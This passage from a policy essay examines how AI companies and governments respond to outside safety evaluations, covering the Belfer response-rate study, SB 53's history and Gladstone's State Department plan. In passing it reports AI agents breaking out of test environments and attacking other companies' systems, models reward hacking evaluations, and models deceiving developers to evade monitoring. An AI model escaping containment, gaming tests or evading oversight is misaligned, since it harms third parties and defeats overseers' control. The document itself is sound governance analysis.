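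The 86% is also not a rate for commissioned research, because the reports include work by academics, who can test a public chatbot without the developer's money or permission. A company may pay more attention to a finding it commissioned, but it also has more control over whether that finding becomes public.

### What counts as a response

Casper and colleagues defined a company response as a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company documented publicly and explicitly attributed to the finding.

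This is a strict test. In the invented example, an evaluator drew dangerous advice out of a developer's model over long conversations. The finding counts as answered if the developer adds a filter that reads whole conversations and credits the evaluator in its system card, but not if it adds the filter without crediting anyone. A general promise of stronger safeguards or a small fix to a large problem doesn't count either. Conceptual use will usually be left out too, because a safety team that designs next year's tests differently has not yet mitigated anything.

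The definition can also make a company look more responsive than it was, because a developer could credit the evaluator for a filter it had already planned. An announced fix may fail, too. After the UK institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The true number of cases of instrumental use could therefore be lower than the 25 documented responses.

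A strict standard still makes sense because anyone can check a public, specific and attributed response. The team therefore concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. "Companies ignored 86% of the dangers" is a different and much stronger claim.

### Fixes that leave no public record

A company can have good reasons to fix a fault without announcing it. Publicly explaining how it blocked a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards) could help the next attacker. The company may have fixed the fault before the evaluator published, or may already have been working on it after finding it in its own tests. It may also have worse reasons, such as not wanting customers or courts to know that the product was unsafe.

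Only the companies know how many of the 154 findings this covers, but some arithmetic shows how much it matters. The assumptions in this table are illustrations, with no data behind them:

| Assumption about the 154 findings | Calculation | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies privately fixed none | 25 / 179 | 14% |
| Companies privately fixed a quarter | (25 + 38.5) / 179 | 35% |
| Companies privately fixed half | (25 + 77) / 179 | 57% |
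| Companies privately fixed three quarters | (25 + 115.5) / 179 | 78% |
| Half needed no response, and companies fixed none of the rest | 25 / (179 − 77) | 25% |

The result is very sensitive to how many findings companies dealt with privately. If they had privately dealt with 65 of the 154 findings (42%), they would have responded to more than half of all significant-risk findings. Excluding any findings that were mistaken or already under control would change the result much less, because it would reduce the denominator without adding responses.

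Some findings are probably mistaken. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes several ways a test can mislead. One is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut without doing the intended work. METR, a non-profit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take people roughly 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted the successes that came from reward hacking.

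Tests can also understate a danger. When the UK institute raised a model's limit in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59%. A test with the lower limit would have missed this improvement, and such errors can keep a real hazard out of the 211.

A better way to detect unannounced fixes is to test the product again. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) did this with commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Overall error had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points among companies that an earlier audit had publicly named for biased results. Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier audit had not targeted, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women. Their results give some idea of what would have happened without the earlier audit, though two firms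 are a small comparison group.

The same line of work also shows that companies can respond narrowly to an audit. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft both released updated software after auditors published results on gender classification, and that both had their smallest disparities on that task. Their disparities on other tasks were still large. An AI developer could similarly block the exact jailbreak in a report and leave close variants working.

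Retesting frontier models is harder because the evaluator needs access to the new version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders the access to reassess them. It also finds that system cards often omit details of how outside testers worked, so a later team may struggle to repeat the test.

In some related cases, companies that said little about a finding also failed to act on it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports that Boucher and colleagues told the makers of commercial language models that invisible changes to a text could be used to attack their systems. The researchers got little response, and most providers did not fix the problem at the time. Piao and colleagues also studied 264 AI vendors' policies on reports of security flaws. Of these vendors, 36% had no channel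 for such reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Vendors that set terms for AI flaws most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. However, most of these vendors are not frontier developers, and a company that has invited an evaluator in has at least one channel for receiving findings.

It seems very likely that companies quietly fixed some of the 154, most likely jailbreaks. Engineers can often block a jailbreak by adjusting a filter they already run, and the US cities most readily adopted this kind of small change to an existing routine. Private fixes are less plausible for findings about a model's capabilities or tendencies, because the remedy may be retraining or restricted access, which customers might notice. A true response rate well above 14% would not be surprising, but no one can tell from the public record whether it is nearer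 30% or 60%.

Even if companies had fixed all 154 problems, the public would have had no way of knowing. The study is therefore strong evidence that companies do not account publicly for what they do about findings, but only weak evidence that they ignore them. Unreported action is hardest to distinguish from neglect where companies publish least. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases from nine Chinese developers. The developers had published a safety result for only 31 of those models, nine of them by launch. They may have run other tests privately, but a company that does not publish its own results is unlikely to publish how it responded to someone else's.

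### What developers say outside assessments are for

*Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) sets out the view of members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. It describes three functions for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can assess robustness using their own methods, which can include attacks on the safeguards. They can also supplement the developer's work by providing expertise or extra staff.

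Robustness assessments are the most likely to turn up something the developer did not expect. But the Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments complement internal safety processes rather than replace them. Internal teams normally judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum wants assessors to produce "actionable recommendations that can meaningfully inform developer decision-making", but it does not ask developers to respond to the recommendations or explain why they rejected one, and it sets no deadline for a response. It presents its report as a description of current practice rather than a standard.

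In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI similarly says that outside evaluations provide additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. It asks evaluators to report which claim they tested, on what system, with what budget, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how they checked for distortions such as reward hacking. Meeting these sensible requests would make a result harder for a company to dismiss. The playbook has no similar list of requests for the developer that receives the result.

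An assessment meant to confirm a claim, such as that a model's safeguards work, can succeed without changing anything. But all 179 findings in the Belfer study were adverse, and a developer that uses outside tests as evidence for its claims ought to explain what it does when the results contradict them. OpenAI has sometimes done so. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI published which of the outside reviewers' recommendations it had adopted for its gpt-oss models and why it had declined the others.

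It can also be unclear who should reply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies on safety, says their safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack clear decision authority. If a framework does not specify who makes decisions, many people in a company can receive an evaluator's report without any of them being responsible for it.

Some critics think evaluations favour AI companies. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that they shift the burden of proof, so that outsiders have to demonstrate danger when companies should have to demonstrate safety. The Belfer figures partly support this, because outsiders reported a significant risk 179 times and usually got no public answer that met the test. But without the evaluators, the public would not have known about most of those risks and could not have asked the companies about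 them.

### Who controls access and publication

Developers decide much of what outside evaluators can find. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. They say this is because the companies control the data, logs and model access that a serious evaluation needs.

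Outside organisations do a fairly small share of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that developers ran 68% of them internally. The same few outside organisations work with multiple developers, and in some cases a developer helps fund the organisation that evaluates it.

Outside evaluators also often get restricted access to the model, little information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Casper is also a co-author of that paper, so he had already argued for wider access when he came to the Belfer study.

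*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that governments and outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on. These tests can show whether the safeguards hold, but may not reveal what the model could do if someone removed them. OpenAI says it gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's reasoning.

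OpenAI has also published parts of its contracts with evaluators, who sign non-disclosure agreements and must get written approval before they publish. The contracts treat the evaluators' work product, and anything a non-public model produces, as OpenAI's confidential information. One excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years and makes an exception for non-commercial research on publicly released versions. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and cites reports by METR and others that came out after such a review. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Even so, an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism.

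These controls affect the Belfer count in ways that are hard to correct for. The 1,120 findings exclude any that evaluators never published. Some unpublished findings may have led the company to fix the problem before release, so excluding them makes developers look less responsive than they are, but excluding any that led to nothing has the opposite effect. Commissioned tests before release are the most likely to stay confidential, so the count is least informative about research that companies commission.

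### Duties to respond in other industries

Casper and colleagues compared the accountability arrangements around AI evaluators with those of oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies might respond more consistently if the AI industry had formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, like those industries do.

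Long-standing US rules impose varying duties to respond to safety findings. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to act on its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation, however, must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the Board sends the Secretary and give reasons for any refusal. A drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must investigate promptly and report it to the regulator within 15 days. Operators of nuclear power stations must correct defects that affect safety and, for significant ones, find the cause and prevent a repeat.

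The example from finance is the closest to commissioned AI research, because the company pays the auditor. If an auditor finds serious illegal acts that managers have failed to deal with, the auditor reports them to the board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board does not, the auditor must tell the Commission. An AI evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement usually has no duty to report findings to a regulator, and may not have the right to do so.

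The transport rule would be the easiest to copy. A developer would have a fixed period to state publicly whether it would act on each serious finding and, if not, why. It could still disagree, which matters because tests can be wrong, and it could withhold details that would help attackers. This would remove much of the uncertainty about the 154 findings, because a company that had already fixed a problem would have to say so. Someone would still have to decide which findings were serious enough to require an answer, and companies could reply with boilerplate.

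The comparison does not prove that a duty would change what companies do. Regulators in the older industries have legal powers and decades of agreed standards, whereas the result of an AI test can depend heavily on how the evaluator set it up. An order can also go unfulfilled, as the experiment in Dominican schools showed.

So far, American legislators have mostly focused on getting assessments done. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers but, as Kalkar and colleagues note, does not require developers to use one. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced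 in July 2026, would go further towards follow-up by having licensed verifiers check every six months that large developers are mitigating catastrophic risks.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. That authority can fine or expel firms that break its rules, so an AI body with the same powers could make developers act on bad test results.

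## California's expert report and the SB 53 law

Binding action rarely follows AI safety research, but California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) within four months of a report its government had commissioned. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025. He had asked for the report a year earlier, when he vetoed a much stricter bill. While the legislature debated SB 53, committee staff compared it with the report topic by topic, so readers can trace which recommendations the law adopted or dropped.

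### From the veto to the signature

The stricter bill was SB 1047, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and created a state board to oversee the rules.

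In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether people used a system in high-risk settings. He also refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he presumably meant evidence of what models can do and how quickly that is changing.

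The same month, he asked three people to prepare a report on suitable safeguards: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
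| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and asks for the report |
| Early 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 18 March 2025 | The working group publishes a draft for comment |
| 17 June 2025 | The working group publishes its final report |
| 8 July 2025 | Wiener's amended bill requires safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports |
| 16 July 2025 | At an Assembly committee's request, Wiener agrees to add outside audits and other measures |
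| 5 September 2025 | New amendments remove the audits and narrow much of the rest |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out eight principles for the working group and described its approach as "trust but verify". It responded to Newsom's call for a trajectory analysis by reviewing existing research and drawing lessons from the history of tobacco, energy and the early internet, without new tests or forecasts. It argued that evidence for policy should include modelling, simulations and historical comparison as well as harms that have already happened. Newsom had asked for evidence before regulation, but the report held that regulation could help produce it and favoured policies that would do so where evidence was thin. It did not argue for or against any particular bill.

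### What the law took from the report

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis for the July hearing that SB 53 "seeks to implement the recommendations of the Working Group Report". Wiener had announced his July amendments in much the same terms. This description became less accurate over the summer. In July the committee wrote that the bill incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" from the group, but in its analysis for a second hearing on 11 September, it wrote that the bill incorporated "some" of them (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

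| Working group's advice | SB 53 after the July hearing | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers publish their safety practices | Protocols, test results and reasons for each release | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Adopted, then weakened |
| Require incident reports from developers and invite them from users | Included some incidents that had harmed nobody | Mostly incidents that cause death or injury | Adopted, then weakened |
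| Protect whistleblowers who report more than breaches of the law | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Adopted, then weakened |
| Support independent outside evaluation | Annual audits from 2030 | Developers disclose how far outsiders took part | Left out |
| Choose thresholds carefully and keep them adjustable | The Attorney General could revise them | A state department advises the legislature | Weakened |

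The law mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies. It applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, which can be part of the system card. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Safety frameworks were previously voluntary promises, so part of their use is now imposed by law.

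But the working group wanted policymakers to set clear standards for what companies disclose, while the law leaves each company to decide how it assesses risk and what counts as too dangerous. The September amendments also removed two disclosure requirements. Under the July text, a developer would have had to publish its reasoning for every decision to release a model. It would also have had to state how much access outside evaluators had, whether they were independent, and what limits it placed on what they could disclose. These disclosures would have made it much easier to tell whether an evaluator's finding had affected a release.

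The group recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and the law follows that design. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents. The law's weakness is its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The July text covered any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), any loss of control that damaged property, and the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. Under the signed law, theft and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, and crossing a threshold doesn't count at all. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring still counts, but only if this materially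 increases the risk of catastrophe. The definition therefore excludes most near misses, although the group had praised reporting systems in other fields for recording them.

The group also noted that whistleblower laws often protect only people who report a breach of the law, while a company that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. SB 53 addresses this by making the framework binding and protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger, but it covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The amendments also removed the July text's protection for contractors, including outside testers and auditors. That text would have barred developers from using contracts to stop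 these organisations from taking serious concerns to the Attorney General, which would have given evaluators under non-disclosure agreements a right they usually lack.

The group's recommendations on outside evaluation had the least effect on the law. It called third-party risk assessment "essential" and recommended safe harbours, which protect independent researchers from legal action when they test a product in good faith. Wiener's text of 8 July did not require audits, which the committee identified as a key element of the report that the bill had not yet addressed. He agreed to add annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The September amendments removed them, and the law has no safe harbour either. ARI, a US advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check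 whether companies comply and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the Attorney General.

The revenue threshold went against the working group's advice. The group thought computing power could serve as a first filter but warned against general measures of company size, because a small company can build a powerful model. It gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The committee quoted the group's doubts about computing power as a reason to add a revenue threshold of $100 million. It wanted to spare start-ups, and noted that Anthropic had recently proposed the same figure. The September amendments raised the threshold to $500 million, although smaller developers of frontier models still have some basic duties.

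At least one late change brought the bill closer to the report, though others moved it further away. The group had advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. The September text accordingly excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

### What the bill contained before the report

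In the spring of 2025, SB 53 was a much smaller bill. It protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener had carried both ideas over from SB 1047 before the working group published its draft report. The Senate passed this version 37–0. When the Assembly committee met in July, the bill's official subject line still listed only CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers, although the bill by then contained much more.

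The bill gained its requirements for safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. Its opening findings also repeat part of the group's fourth principle word for word. Another finding copies the sixth principle's list of ways to increase transparency (whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing) but omits third-party evaluations. The drafter evidently worked from the report and decided against including that item.

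One of the committee's amendments is better evidence of instrumental use than the copied findings, which don't oblige anyone to do anything. In its report, the working group had quoted two developers' warnings based on their own tests. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. In its July analysis, the committee reproduced both quotations and pointed out that the bill covered companies' testing procedures but not the thresholds that would lead them to act. Wiener agreed to add the thresholds, and the signed law still requires them.

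It is less clear that the whole package of transparency measures depended on the report, since Wiener would have known of such measures without it. SB 1047 already contained safety protocols with redacted copies for the public, outside audits and whistleblower protection, and its final text included incident reports. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, by the time of the July hearing. Leading developers were also publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as Anthropic noted in its letter supporting SB 53.

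Wiener could draw on SB 1047 from the start, but he needed to know which of its measures the governor might accept, and a report from the governor's own experts was the best available guide. Most of the measures he revived came back only after the final report, so the report probably determined which parts of SB 1047 returned, and when. It was not the reason for the whistleblower protections, though it may have affected their details.

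### Would Newsom have signed it anyway?

Newsom wrote in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), a year after he signed SB 53, that the law "built on the recommendations" of his experts. This account flatters him, and comparing the law with his veto message raises some doubts about it.

Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, but SB 53 has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test for its main duties. His second was that SB 1047 didn't treat high-risk and low-risk settings differently, and SB 53 doesn't either. SB 53 does put a lighter burden on companies than SB 1047 would have, with no ban on unsafe releases, no mandatory shutdown capability and no audits. The maximum penalty for a first offence under SB 1047 would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million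 if the computing cost $100 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. If the burden on companies was the real obstacle in 2024, Newsom might have signed an equally light bill without any report.

On the other hand, Newsom had publicly made evidence a condition, and signing a successor to SB 1047 without any would have been awkward. The report gave him evidence to cite. This use would count as symbolic, but it might still have had a real effect, because without the report the law could have come later or not at all. Requesting the report also helped Newsom tactically, since it let him veto SB 1047 while showing that he took the issue seriously, and it gave him nine months before anyone could expect an answer. Hanney and colleagues' point that a commissioned study can give politicians a useful breathing space seems fair here, since a law did follow.

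The working group wanted outside evaluation and the bill's opponents did not, so it is a useful test of how much the report mattered to Newsom. The committee wrote in its September analysis that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and it listed the removal of the audits first among the changes. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reported that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Newsom signed it without the audits. That doesn't prove he ignored his experts, since he may have preferred a weak law to none, and ARI quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Still, there is better public evidence that the report shaped the bill's text than that it changed his mind about signing.

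### How both sides argued from the report

Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both cited the working group. Anthropic wrote to the legislature that the bill fit the group's direction and applied "trust but verify" through disclosure. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, quoted both the group's warning against thresholds based on company size and its advice to be careful about publishing details of specific vulnerabilities.

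Both sides used the report politically, choosing the passages that suited them. Anthropic did not mention that the bill had just lost its main means of verification. Still, Newsom's veto had left open whether the state had enough evidence to regulate frontier models at all, while the trade associations' letter was mostly about which companies to cover, how quickly they should report incidents and how large the fines should be. The report probably contributed to this change, although a much milder bill would also have drawn milder objections.

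The idea of using regulation to generate evidence also lasted. A month after the signature, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Singer had been one of the report's two lead writers, so this shows only that he still held the view. The spread of similar legislation is more informative. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with a law in California and bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

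It is hard to say how much of this consensus came from California. New York's legislature passed its bill before SB 53 was law, and according to the working group's report, New York and Illinois were already considering published protocols and annual audits. The states could have influenced each other, or the same public concern could have led to all of the bills. Conceptual use of the report is plausible, but the report was more likely one of several sources of the idea than its origin.

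### Why some recommendations survived

The report met three of the four conditions for uptake. Its timing was very good because SB 53 had passed the Senate and was waiting in the Assembly, so Wiener could still add the recommendations to the bill. The draft had also given him three months' notice of what the group was likely to say.

The working group had written general principles and deliberately avoided endorsing a bill, so it also mattered that capable people were there to turn the principles into clauses. Wiener had drafted legislation on the subject before, and the committee's staff searched the report for recommendations he had missed, which is how the audits and capability thresholds entered the bill.

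The third advantage was that Newsom, who commissioned the report, also held the final decision and had said publicly that he wanted an answer. People who commission research rarely have this much authority. But he could decide only whether to sign the bill, while the legislature controlled its text. The committee and the bill's author could not keep the audits in the bill even after both had agreed to them.

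The recommendations that fit existing routines were generally the ones that became law. Large developers were already writing safety frameworks and system cards, and the law requires them to continue. Incident reports go to an existing emergency office, and whistleblowers' reports go to the Attorney General, who already ran a hotline. The law left out audits, which would have needed an industry that barely existed, as commenters on the draft report had pointed out. The same pattern appeared in US cities that readily improved letters they already sent but rarely started sending new ones.

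However, companies also had the most reason to dislike the new arrangements, so we cannot tell from this case whether inertia or opposition was responsible. For the audits, the 2030 start date suggests that opposition mattered more, because lawmakers had already allowed more than four years for the auditing industry to develop and still removed the requirement.

### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In November the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to carry out the law, with Singer again as lead writer. The study calls SB 53 a critical first step and says that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some basic questions were still open, including which companies the law should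 cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

These are much the same gaps that the September 2025 amendments had left. The study cannot settle whether the law has made AI safer, because it was written mainly to guide officials and the law's data are only beginning to arrive. The first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due in January 2027, along with the first advice on thresholds. The study is also not independent, because Singer and Cuéllar had helped write the 2025 report and were assessing an approach they had designed. By the time the study came out, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, and another contributor, Michael Chen, had joined the state office that receives the incident reports. Moves like these can bring a report's ideas into an organization even if nobody there cites it.

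In 2026, before there was official data to judge the law by, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to consult national experts and recommend changes to the law within two months. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes this as a change of position in response to public alarm, since parts of the order revived the bill he had vetoed. Newsom asked about placing independent verifiers inside AI companies, having them check the companies' safety frameworks, and requiring a "kill switch". He also asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents that would cover the recent ones. The bill's July 2025 text covered loss of control that damaged property, but lawmakers later removed that provision.

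Newsom's own experts recommended outside evaluation in June 2025, but he signed a law without it. Fifteen months later, after a series of incidents and with less resistance from the industry, he asked for it himself. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they would commit to outside monitoring, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The incidents seem to have persuaded him after the report had failed to. Still, the report and the committee's work may have made it easier to act quickly, because a detailed version of the policy already existed.

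The second report appeared on 18 November 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom's order had already named most of these measures and asked whether they were feasible and likely to work, so the report's support for them is unsurprising. The clearest addition to the measures in the order is a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

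California politicians quickly began using this report. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reported on 1 December that, according to Newsom, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on it. Newsom also planned an executive order to let agencies prepare for laws the legislature had not yet passed. But Newsom, who commissioned the report, is nearing the end of his term, so the decision on the bills will probably fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law.

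## The US State Department's AI action plan and the International AI Safety Report

California's expert report reached the legislature while a bill on the same subject was pending. Two other government-commissioned reports had no such bill to inform. In 2022, a bureau of the US State Department hired a small company, Gladstone AI, to study AI risks, and received a plan for the whole federal government. In 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England set up the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the evidence on advanced AI that makes no policy recommendations.

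### How the State Department came to order a plan

Gladstone, the company that wrote the study, had done much to create the demand for it. According to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, two of its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, began briefing US officials on AI in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for dealing with them. Late that year the brothers found the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and has a mandate to deal with risks from new technologies. After more briefings, the bureau invited bids in October 2022 for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, which had four staff, won the $250,000 contract.

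So the work did begin with a fairly small decision. But the contract dates from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the resulting plan went far beyond the bureau's list of risks. Gladstone worked on it for 13 months and spoke to more than 200 people, including government officials, cloud providers, weapons experts and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It delivered the 247-page plan on 26 February 2024 and published it two weeks later.

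Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, warned that hostile states or criminals could steal advanced AI and use it as a weapon, and that developers could lose control of their own systems. They thought competition between the labs made both dangers worse. Their plan has five parts, which they called lines of effort:

| Line of effort | Main proposals | Who would have had to act |
|---|---|---|
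| Interim safeguards | An observatory to track AI, temporary rules for developers, a task force to oversee them, controls on the supply of AI chips | The President and several agencies |
| Preparedness | Training for officials, a system of warning signs, contingency plans | Several agencies |
| Research and standards | Federal money for safety research, safety and security standards | Several agencies, with funds from Congress |
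| Permanent regulation | A new agency to license AI development, criminal and civil liability | Congress |
| International controls | Safeguards in international law, an international AI agency, joint control of the supply chain | The State Department, the President and other governments |

The most drastic part was the licensing scheme, under which frontier developers would need the new agency's permission to train a model above a certain level of computing power. Above a higher level, training would be illegal. As an example, Gladstone suggested setting the ban just above the computing power used to train GPT-4 and Gemini, then the most advanced models. The agency could raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to be dangerous.

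Gladstone used a "breakout timeline" to judge how strict such rules should be. This is the time someone starting from scratch would need to match the best existing AI. In Gladstone's worked example, the rules would keep that time at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions. Regulators could change the figure to suit the warning time emergency planners needed. Gladstone also wanted the government to consider banning publication of the weights of powerful models, with possible jail sentences.

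Interviews are a good way to find out what insiders worry about, but a weak basis for estimating how likely a disaster is. Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that Gladstone asked experts at frontier labs to estimate the chance that an AI incident in 2024 could have "global and irreversible effects". Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone called the estimates informal and probably biased, and wrote that some of its recommendations might be flawed and that specialists needed to check them.

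### A bureau that could not regulate AI companies

The plan's first page states that its contents do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN while confirming that the department had commissioned the work. In response to the plan, the White House praised the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed four months before Gladstone delivered the plan.

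The bureau could have carried out very little of the plan, even if it had fully supported it. The Future of Life Institute's guide to federal AI bodies describes the bureau's job as nonproliferation and international security policy and related programmes. It has no power to license American companies. The Commerce Department runs export controls on chips, and only Congress could create a licensing agency or make a training run illegal. International law was closer to the bureau's work, but a treaty needs the President, the Senate and other countries.

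The bureau could monitor AI, pay for projects and try to persuade other parts of the government. Persuading them would have made it an intermediary for a report it had publicly declined to endorse.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has a similar name to the State Department's plan, shows how much it matters who issues the recommendations. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations, although much of the work was unfinished. The White House was mostly instructing agencies it already directs, and it chose goals they could plausibly achieve in the near term. Such a plan is already close to being a decision, so outside researchers shouldn't be expected to match its success rate. The progress does suggest that agencies can move quickly on a long list of AI recommendations when their superiors want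 them to.

### What became of Gladstone's recommendations

Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban on large training runs. Existing policy used computing thresholds to trigger extra reporting and regulatory requirements, and Allen thought only an outside shock would change that approach. Congress has not enacted the ban or created the licensing agency.

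Some of Gladstone's milder proposals resemble things the government did, but the dates make it hard to credit the company. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the same month the bureau invited bids. The Commerce Department announced an institute to test advanced AI in November 2023, while Gladstone was still writing. Harris and colleagues recognised this overlap and suggested that existing or recently created offices could take on some of the functions they proposed.

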